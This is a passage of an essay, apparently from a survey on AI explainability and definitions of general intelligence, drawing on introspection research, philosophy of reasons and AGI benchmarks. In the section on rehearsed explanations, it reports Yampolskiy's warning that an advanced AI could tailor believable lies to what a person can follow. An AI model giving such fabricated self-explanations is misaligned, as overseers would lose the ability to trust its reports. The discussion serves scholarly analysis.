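| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have described the method correctly about 17% of the time. So people knew what had mattered to them much better than how they had combined it into a decision.

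Earlier studies had found less self-knowledge. Morris and colleagues think this was partly because earlier researchers assumed that everyone adds up all the attributes according to their weights. Only 40% of the participants did this, so the older method would have misjudged many of the others.

The participants might still have been inferring their reasons from their choices, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. To check this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to an observer, who was paid for accuracy. The observers' average correlation was lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, even though the participants had not been paid for accuracy. Observers who resembled the participant in traits such as age and background did no better than the others. The participants therefore seem to have had information about themselves that nobody could get from watching them. Researchers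 have run the same kind of comparison on language models, with much less consistent results.

Specialists had not expected people to do so well. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation. The scientists' mean prediction was 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Their mean prediction for the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

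Conditions in the study favoured accurate reports. The options came as lists of attributes, participants repeated the choices 100 times, and the researchers told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Few decisions outside a laboratory meet these conditions. Participants' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who considered themselves introspective were not reliably more accurate.

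Attention may partly explain why these results differ from the older ones. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* (2025) discusses whether training people to attend to their own thinking would improve their reports. People tend to like things more when they have seen them before, but typically don't mention this as a reason. One possible test is whether they begin to mention it after training, which would mean the influence had been open to introspection all along.

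Świechowski says that people are rarely unable to explain themselves, but he gives no figure, and none of these experiments measured how often people explain their everyday decisions correctly. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that people can often say which considerations they deliberately weighed, especially if they were paying attention, but are poor at identifying influences they didn't notice.

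### Minsky and Papert, Norvig and Hinton

Several prominent AI researchers have said that people explain themselves poorly, although they were not all making the same point. In a discussion of vision and thinking in *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, Minsky and Papert (1972) observed that people's descriptions of their mental processes, however eloquent, rarely agree with one another or with how people perform. They believed people have to learn to analyse their own thinking, much as scientists develop theories.

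Minsky and Papert's view counts directly against Świechowski's conclusion. They say that to solve new problems, an intelligent agent must know how to plan, test and correct its own procedures, but it need not be able to put this knowledge into words, as long as something equivalent is at work somewhere in the system.

Minsky and Papert also give an example of an incomplete explanation that was useful. In a common kind of puzzle, figure A changes into figure B, and the solver must find the figure that C would change into by the same rule. A child who picks the right answer might say that you get from A to B by moving the big circle down, and from C to the answer by moving the big triangle down. They point out that this leaves out how the child found the rule and why the child ignored other possible rules. Yet it suggested a procedure: describe the figures, describe the change, and apply the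 same change to C. Thomas Evans wrote a program along these lines in 1964, and it did about as well as fifteen-year-olds on standard tests.

Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'* reports a talk in Sydney by Peter Norvig, then Google's research director. While discussing fairness, he said that people make a decision first and generate an explanation when asked, and that it "may not be the true explanation". He expected machine learning to work the same way, with one system trained to answer and a second trained to explain the first.

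Norvig gave the example of a refused loan. The lender may say that the applicant had too little collateral when the real reason was skin colour, and a single explanation can't reveal which it was. A bias would show up as a pattern across a large collection of decisions. He therefore wanted checks on outputs in addition to explanations, whether a person or a machine had made the decisions.

Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in a 2018 interview with *Wired* that it would be a disaster if regulators insisted that developers explain how their AI systems work. He argued that people can't explain how they do most things either. In his example, an employer relies partly on gut feeling when hiring someone, and has to make up a story if asked to explain the decision. He suggested that regulators should judge a system by how well it performs.

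Norvig and Hinton were discussing how society should check machines, not defining intelligence. Their remarks still weaken Świechowski's first step if they are right about people, but the results of Morris and colleagues suggest that both overstated the case. Even if people explained themselves very badly, regulators might still have reason to ask more of machines. A lender may use one model for every applicant, so a hidden bias could affect far more people than one loan officer's prejudice.

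### Reasons and mechanisms

The debate so far has treated an explanation as a report on the process that produced a decision. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, start instead from the fact that people have long given reasons for their decisions without knowing anything about the structure of their brains. Cappelen and Dever conclude that one can explain what a system does without knowing its internal computations.

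They illustrate this with Lucie, who applies for a mortgage. A neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550, which is too low. The bank offers to show her the network, with ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections, and then the whole calculation for her case. She wants a reason, but she can't learn from any of this whether the problem was her income, her late card payments or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. She couldn't learn the reason from a scan of a loan officer's brain either.

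"Reason" itself has several meanings, which Cappelen and Dever take from the philosophy of action:

- A normative reason counts in favour of an action. Child obesity may be a reason for a government to tax sugary drinks.
- A motivating reason is the consideration on which someone acts. If John punches Peter because Peter betrayed him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason.
- An explanatory reason accounts for why the action happened. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, since he wouldn't have thrown it if he hadn't found out.

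The normative reason for a decision can differ from the reason it was made. Legislators might have voted for the tax because many of them owned shares in companies that sell bottled water. A minister who defends the tax by citing child obesity would then be giving a good normative reason that had nothing to do with the vote.

Świechowski's first step combines two abilities that this distinction separates. Justifying a decision takes a good normative reason, while explaining the thinking behind it takes an accurate account of what motivated the person. The participants in the choice blindness experiment could justify their choice without being able to explain it, since earrings are as good a reason as any for liking a photograph. Besold and Uckelman note that people are good at inventing justifications after the fact, but that we don't generally accept these as adequate explanations.

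Cappelen and Dever argue that a reason must have content, or be about something. SmartCredit can't have a reason for calling Lucie a high risk unless its output of 550 means that she is a high risk. They hold that this meaning comes from facts outside the network, such as how people trained it and what they use it for, and that no one can find it by studying the network's connections. Having meaning is only the first step toward giving reasons, however. They don't claim to have shown how a machine could give them, and they accept that Lucie still can't get a justification out of SmartCredit.

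Their argument doesn't show that internal structure is irrelevant to explanation, a stronger conclusion that also tempts them. Germs were relevant to explaining disease long before people knew that germs caused it. P.S.'s mistake about the shovel became clear only because the researchers knew what each half of his brain had seen. Someone who doubts a machine's stated reason may likewise learn something from its internal activity.

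One of their own examples suggests that the need may be greater for machines. A network trained to recognise stop signs learns some property that separates its two sets of training photographs, but this may be an obscure numerical pattern that merely tends to accompany stop signs. Changes to the image too small for a person to notice can then make the network fail. If it could talk, it might give the misleading reason that it had reacted because there was a stop sign. People can usually accept one another's reasons partly because they see and classify things in much the same way, which they can't assume of a neural network.

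### The version that survives

How strong Świechowski's argument is depends on what "explain itself" means, because a machine can't fall short of human level by lacking an ability that people lack too:

| What the machine would have to do | Can people do it? |
|---|---|
| Describe the mechanism that produced its decision | No |
| Name everything that influenced the decision | No, they often miss influences they didn't notice |
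| Say which considerations it deliberately weighed | Often, but some people do it badly |
| Give reasons that others can assess | Usually |

The first two requirements are too strict. The third is reasonable if the standard is human performance, which in the films study was an average correlation of 0.57.

The fourth gives the version of the argument that holds up. A machine that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks must be able to give reasons for its decisions, because giving reasons is one of those tasks. A doctor has to defend a diagnosis to colleagues, and an engineer has to defend a design. A machine that made equally good diagnoses but could not justify them would be unable to do part of the doctor's job.

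Giving a reason also requires applying it consistently, not just stating it plausibly. A loan officer who refuses one applicant because of arrears should refuse a similar applicant with arrears, or point to a difference between them. If the officer approves the second applicant and can't say why, the arrears no longer justify the first refusal. A machine should be just as consistent, and an outsider can check this by submitting both applications. Current language models give reasons easily but apply them less dependably. GPT-5.2, for example, changed its choice when the men and women in a dilemma changed places.

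This version is much weaker than the original. It holds because human-level AI can, by definition, do what people do, including give reasons. It doesn't show that a machine must be able to give reasons to be good at anything else. A system that could plan, learn and make discoveries but not justify itself would fall short of human level in one respect, but most people would still call it intelligent, as Schank and Owens's remarks about missing features suggest. This version also doesn't rule out neural networks, since a network can learn to give reasons without having a readable mechanism.

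The argument also gives no reason to ask a machine to be more accurate about itself than people are. Michie's concern about control and Norvig's concern about fairness may give good reasons, but those would apply to a powerful machine whether or not it was intelligent in the human sense.

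## Whether the ability to explain belongs in a test of general intelligence

Human-level AI has to be able to give reasons for its decisions. Whether a test of general intelligence should check for this separately depends on what the test measures. The book that popularised the term AGI came close to including this ability in its early definition, which described systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*). Later definitions are mostly based on results.

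### What the definitions measure

The most abstract definition is in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. The agent's score is:

Υ = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Simpler environments get more weight, so one with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 5-bit description has a weight of 1/32. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) calls the definition non-anthropocentric and adds that it is only asymptotically computable, which makes it hard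 to turn into a practical test.

Legg and Hutter's formula for intelligence has no term for explanation. An agent gets credit for explaining only in environments that reward it, and an environment containing a person who judges explanations would probably take a very long program to describe, so it would have little weight in the score. Explaining the world to itself might help an agent earn rewards. Legg and Hutter say that an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, though *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) does not accept this principle as a basis for the measure. An agent that earned the same rewards without any hypotheses would still get the same score.

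In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and others at Google DeepMind proposed "Levels of AGI", which rates AI systems by how well they perform and how many kinds of task they can do, regardless of the processes behind those capabilities. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reports that Morris and her colleagues left out processes because researchers have little insight into the workings of many AI systems, but allowed that future definitions might include processes. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that they consider some metacognitive abilities necessary for generality, such as knowing when to ask a person for clarification. That ability requires a system to recognise a gap in its knowledge, but not to justify a decision.

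Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They adapt tests of human mental ability and give ten areas, such as reasoning, memory and vision, 10% each. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model they tested, scored 57%. Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg and Morris, also list ten faculties. They propose comparing a system's score on each with the scores of a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Both lists include abilities related to explanation:

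| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the world | Induction (finding the rules behind a phenomenon) | Abductive reasoning; proposing new scientific hypotheses |
| Knowing about oneself | No separate entry | Knowing one's limits and habits; judging how likely one is to be right; noticing errors |
| Explaining one's own decisions to others | No separate entry | No separate entry |

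Induction is worth 4% of the total in the first list, so a system that could not do it could still score 96%. It would not be AGI, because Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, but readers could not tell from the score alone what was missing, so they recommend publishing the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition doesn't state whether performing when prompted is enough. That matters for explanation because a language model may give good reasons only when asked.

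Neither list rules out explanation as a skill. Someone who explains a decision well uses self-knowledge, writing ability and an idea of what the listener knows, and both lists cover at least some of these. But a system could do well on each ability separately and still give misleading reasons for what it did.

### Four tests of understanding

Bieger and Thórisson (2017), in *Evaluating Understanding*, include explanation explicitly. They want to know whether a system understands something, by which they mean that it has an accurate model of the thing's parts, of the causal and other relations between them, and of its relations to the rest of the world. They propose four kinds of test and illustrate them with electronic circuits. The loan model can illustrate them too:

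| Test | Question about the loan model | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | What score does an applicant with a high income and arrears get? | 60 |
| Goal achievement | How can this applicant get a loan by changing one answer on the form? | Clear the arrears |
| Explanation | An applicant has had a high income for years, cleared the arrears last week and now qualifies. Why? | Because the arrears are gone |
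| Re-creation | Can you build a different formula that makes the same decisions? | 100·I·A, with the same pass mark of 70 |

The first test can also be reversed to require abduction, which means inferring the possible causes of a result. An applicant with 60 points must have a high income and arrears, but a refusal alone is compatible with three of the four combinations. A system that understands the model should list all three. Even a system that understands the model perfectly can't always identify a single cause.

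Bieger and Thórisson say that a system cannot pass the explanation test by printing out everything it knows, even if all of it is accurate. It has to select the factors that answer the question, "no more and no less". High income, for example, is also necessary for the approval, but it was there before the result changed, so it does not explain the change.

The circuit version of re-creation shows why they value it. A system that understands logic gates should be able to build an OR gate, which is on when either input is on, from one AND gate and three NOT gates:

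A or B = not (not A and not B)

To do this, it has to distinguish what makes something an OR gate from the details that don't matter, because copying the usual design won't work.

Prediction is the least thorough of their four tests, because a system can often predict from correlations alone. They accept that a system without understanding might pass some of the tests, but think it unlikely to pass all four. They consider the ability to acquire new understanding more important to general intelligence than understanding any one thing, so an examiner would test a system before and after it learned about something unfamiliar. They suggest that understanding may be necessary for general intelligence, though not sufficient.

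All four tests still use only behaviour as evidence, as "Levels of AGI" does, but they use it as a sign of something inside the system. Language models have created a practical problem for examiners, because a system might explain fluently without understanding. Examiners had little reason to worry about this when Bieger and Thórisson wrote, since almost no AI system could explain anything then.

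### Agents that cannot communicate

A machine might learn quickly and achieve its goals in any environment without being able to communicate with anyone. It would score highly on Legg and Hutter's formula, and it seems arbitrary to deny that it is intelligent just because it can't answer an examiner.

Bieger and Thórisson have a good reply to this: an explanation doesn't have to be in a human language. It can be in a specialised code, or the system can explain "simply by doing". If a circuit gives the wrong output and a silent robot replaces the one faulty gate, the robot has shown that it knows what caused the fault.

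This reply preserves the explanation test but makes it much less distinctive. Replacing the gate also achieves the goal of repairing the circuit, so the test partly overlaps with the goal test. The remaining requirement is to identify causes, which a silent agent can do. Requiring a machine to tell people about those causes makes sense only if it is supposed to match people. Definitions of intelligence based on matching people already assume some communication. Burnell and colleagues include producing speech and text among their ten faculties, and a system must be able to communicate to ask for clarification.

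### Rehearsed explanations

A system could also learn to recite explanations without understanding them, as a student might when explaining why the seasons change. A language model is trained on far more explanations than any student has read.

Bieger and Thórisson recommend follow-up questions that a memorised answer doesn't cover. One way is to change the level of detail. If a system says a picture shows a dog because it has fur, two ears and a leash, the examiner can ask why it thinks a particular part is an ear. Another is to add a twist, such as asking someone who can explain tennis how they would play it in microgravity. A sensible answer requires some understanding of both tennis and microgravity.

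These questions are good at detecting memorised answers, but less good at detecting plausible answers made up for each new question, which current language models can produce. This may not matter much for explanations of the world. If a system's answers remain correct however the examiner varies the questions, it has the knowledge the test is meant to measure, wherever that knowledge came from.

Self-explanations are harder to test this way, because the examiner doesn't know the right answer. A system can give reasons for its decision that are consistent and detailed but false. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* warns that an advanced AI could tailor believable lies to what a particular person knows and can follow. The examiner therefore has to check the explanation against the system's decisions in similar cases.

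### Explanations too complex for people

The same paper, by Roman Yampolskiy, contains the best-known argument that an advanced AI may be unable to explain itself to people. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no person could completely understand any completely accurate explanation of it.

One of Yampolskiy's arguments comes from data compression. To be useful, an explanation must be shorter than a full description of the model and its input, yet keep everything relevant to the decision. But no method can shorten every possible description without losing information. For example, there are eight strings of three bits and only seven shorter strings, counting the empty one, so at least one of the eight can't have a shorter version of its own. Yampolskiy argues that a system restricted to decisions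 it can explain briefly would sometimes have to pass over the best decision.

He also compares explanations to proofs. A chess program could justify giving up its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Other justifications might be too long for anyone to read or too difficult to follow. He adds that some true mathematical statements have no proof, so any decisions that correspond to such statements have no explanation. He admits that this comparison might not preserve what the decisions are about.

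The counting argument proves that some descriptions can't be shortened, but it doesn't show that this is true of the decisions people care about. A short explanation can be completely accurate about a decision while leaving out most of the model. For example, "the applicant has arrears" is enough to explain a refusal by the loan model, because arrears guarantee a refusal whatever else is on the form. Someone who also wants to know the score needs more information, but that is a different question. Bieger and Thórisson's requirement to include only what the question calls for can therefore serve as a reply to Yampolskiy, though it doesn't help when a decision depends on thousands of small factors at once.

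If Yampolskiy is right about such decisions, a test that required a complete explanation of each one would fail the most capable machines because of the examiner's limitations. It would also fail people, since most people, as Yampolskiy points out, can't explain how they recognise a face. He suggests that unexplainability affects every sufficiently complex intelligence. Complete and accurate self-explanation therefore can't be a condition of general intelligence. An examiner can still ask for explanations of decisions that people can follow, such as the queen sacrifice.

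### Likeness to people

All of this assumes that people are the right standard. Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, argues that they aren't, because people are not general intelligences, by which he means agents that can learn anything any other agent can learn. He imagines a company that presents a human-level AI that can't multiply 317 by 913 and explains that most people can't either. Such a machine would match people without being general.

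He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun's example of something no person could learn. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If a surgeon reconnected them in a random but fixed order, the picture would contain the same information. LeCun says the brain would still never learn to see equally well, even if the operation took place in infancy. The brain relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture.

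In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) calls "human-level" a sociological comparison rather than a definition. He argues that people differ widely and that nobody has agreed on which people, which tasks, or how much time and help a comparison should allow.

A test that rewards explanations people find satisfying could favour a machine that thinks in human concepts over an equally capable one that doesn't. Bieger and Thórisson allow a system to explain things in terms of its own observations and models, but concede that people may then have trouble interpreting the answer.

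The best defence of a human standard is that it suits a particular purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people as the only existing example of general intelligence and say their definition is about human-level AI. If the goal is to find out whether a machine can do what people do, the test should measure its likeness to people in the relevant respects. Yampolskiy's argument then shows that human-level AI and AGI in his universal sense need different tests. A test of human-level AI should include explaining things to people, while a test of universal AGI would have to judge a machine's grasp of causes without relying on what people find clear.

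### The dispute in *Nature*

In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that machines had already reached human-level intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can. Their main point is that we should judge machines as we judge other people, by what they do and say. When we assess other people, they write, "we do not attempt to peer inside their heads to verify understanding" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

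Johnson, who wrote about the argument for the university, describes three tiers of evidence:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance in olympiads, and problem-solving at PhD level in several fields.
- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

The four researchers believed that the best language models had reached the first two, and that few people ever reach the third. They took this view before the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP.

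On this view, a good explanation is one more behaviour that counts towards intelligence, and no single test is decisive. A machine can count as intelligent even if nobody can explain it. One of the four, Leon Bergen, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems. In reply to critics who say that language models have no model of the world, the four argue that having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. A counterfactual explanation contains such a prediction, so in effect they treat a skill closely related to explanation as enough to show knowledge of the world.

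*AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), a reply in *Nature*, argues that comparing people with language models is unfair because they are not black boxes to the same degree. Nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, and we have no alternative to describing it as intelligent. Engineers built language models and know that the models work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci considers this mechanism enough to explain what the models do, even if its complexity makes individual outputs hard to trace. To establish AGI, researchers would need evidence that the known mechanism can't fully account for a system's behaviour.

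If a model's answers are no evidence of intelligence because text prediction produces them, then neither are its explanations, however good they are. But no machine seems able to meet this standard, because every designed machine does what its mechanism makes it do. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would imply that people were not intelligent either. "It predicts text" is also a poor explanation of a particular answer, because it applies equally to right and wrong answers, just as "neurons fire" applies to everything a person does.

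The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a more persuasive objection in a comment on the Daily Nous article. He imagines a table that lists a suitable reply to every possible message. A machine using this table could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Such a table is physically impossible, because 26 letters and a space can form about 10¹⁴³ messages of 100 characters, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin's point is that behaviour alone doesn't define intelligence.

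He concludes that to infer intelligence from behaviour, we look for the best explanation of that behaviour, so we should use everything we know, including how the system came about. A shopper can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after hearing that many people are making convincing imitations. Likewise, an explanation that would show understanding in a person may be weaker evidence of it in a machine trained on billions of human explanations.

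How much weaker the evidence is depends on whether the machine could have copied the explanation. Claude probably didn't succeed with the cryptographic seeds by imitation, since no published text contained the answer. An original and checkable explanation is therefore much better evidence than a fluent account of something well known.

### Necessary, sufficient or only evidence

A necessary condition of general intelligence is one that every generally intelligent system meets. Any system that meets a sufficient condition is generally intelligent. Evidence only makes general intelligence more or less likely.

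The ability to explain is clearly not sufficient for general intelligence. MYCIN could explain its reasoning, but it could reason only about infections. Deutsch comes closest to treating explanation as sufficient, but he means the ability to create new explanations of anything, not just to give good explanations of some things.

Whether a test of general intelligence should require the ability to explain depends on the kind of explanation. A human-level AI must be able to give people reasons, but a silent agent could be general in Legg and Hutter's sense. Neither needs to give a complete account of its own workings. It is harder to say whether a general agent must identify causes for its own use. Thórisson's explanation hypothesis implies that every general learner does this, but nobody has yet tested the hypothesis properly.

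As evidence, explanation is useful whatever the answer to that. Suppose that 95% of generally intelligent systems would pass a certain explanation test, and that half of all narrower systems would too. A pass then multiplies the odds of general intelligence by:

0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9

If the chance that the system is generally intelligent was 50% before the test, a pass raises it to about 66%. If the examiner adds unfamiliar twists and only 5% of the narrower systems still pass, a pass multiplies the odds by 19 and raises the chance from 50% to 95%. The numbers are invented, but they show why follow-up questions matter so much. If many intelligent systems couldn't communicate with the examiner, far fewer than 95% of them would pass, and a failure would be weaker evidence against intelligence.

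Majumdar proves that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether that system is an AGI. This includes a system's assessment of itself, so a machine's explanation of why it is generally intelligent couldn't settle the question. The result doesn't prevent examiners from collecting strong evidence about a particular machine on a particular range of tasks.

### Explanation as a condition of use

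Whether a system must be explainable before people use it has little to do with its intelligence. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain herself when she hits her brother, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts to dance and can't say why. It would be a mistake to conclude from the first case that children in general must be explainable.

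Robbins applies the same reasoning to AI. A loan refusal can seriously harm someone, so it requires an explanation, whoever makes the decision. A program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest doesn't need to explain itself. It detected 93% of cases, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. Doctors don't have to explain how they recognise a suspicious mole, so he would not require an explanation from a program that recognises them better, particularly since the only consequence is a biopsy.

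For decisions that do need explaining, he argues that an explanation helps a supervisor only if the supervisor already knows which considerations are acceptable. But in that case, he says, programmers could write those considerations into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning.

The catch is weaker than it looks, because people can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how to combine them. A lender may be sure that income and arrears are legitimate considerations and postcode is not, yet not know that a high income and a clean record together deserve 20 extra points. Machine learning can find that number, and an explanation can still show whether the model uses the postcode.

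Robbins's low-risk examples also need some care. A footnote in his paper acknowledges that operators might come to assume a caller is safe whenever the program gives no alert. The mole classifier performs worse on dark skin, and Robbins notes that this isn't because it uses skin colour as a reason. Like the bias in Norvig's loan example, the problem is visible across many cases but probably not in the explanation of a single one.
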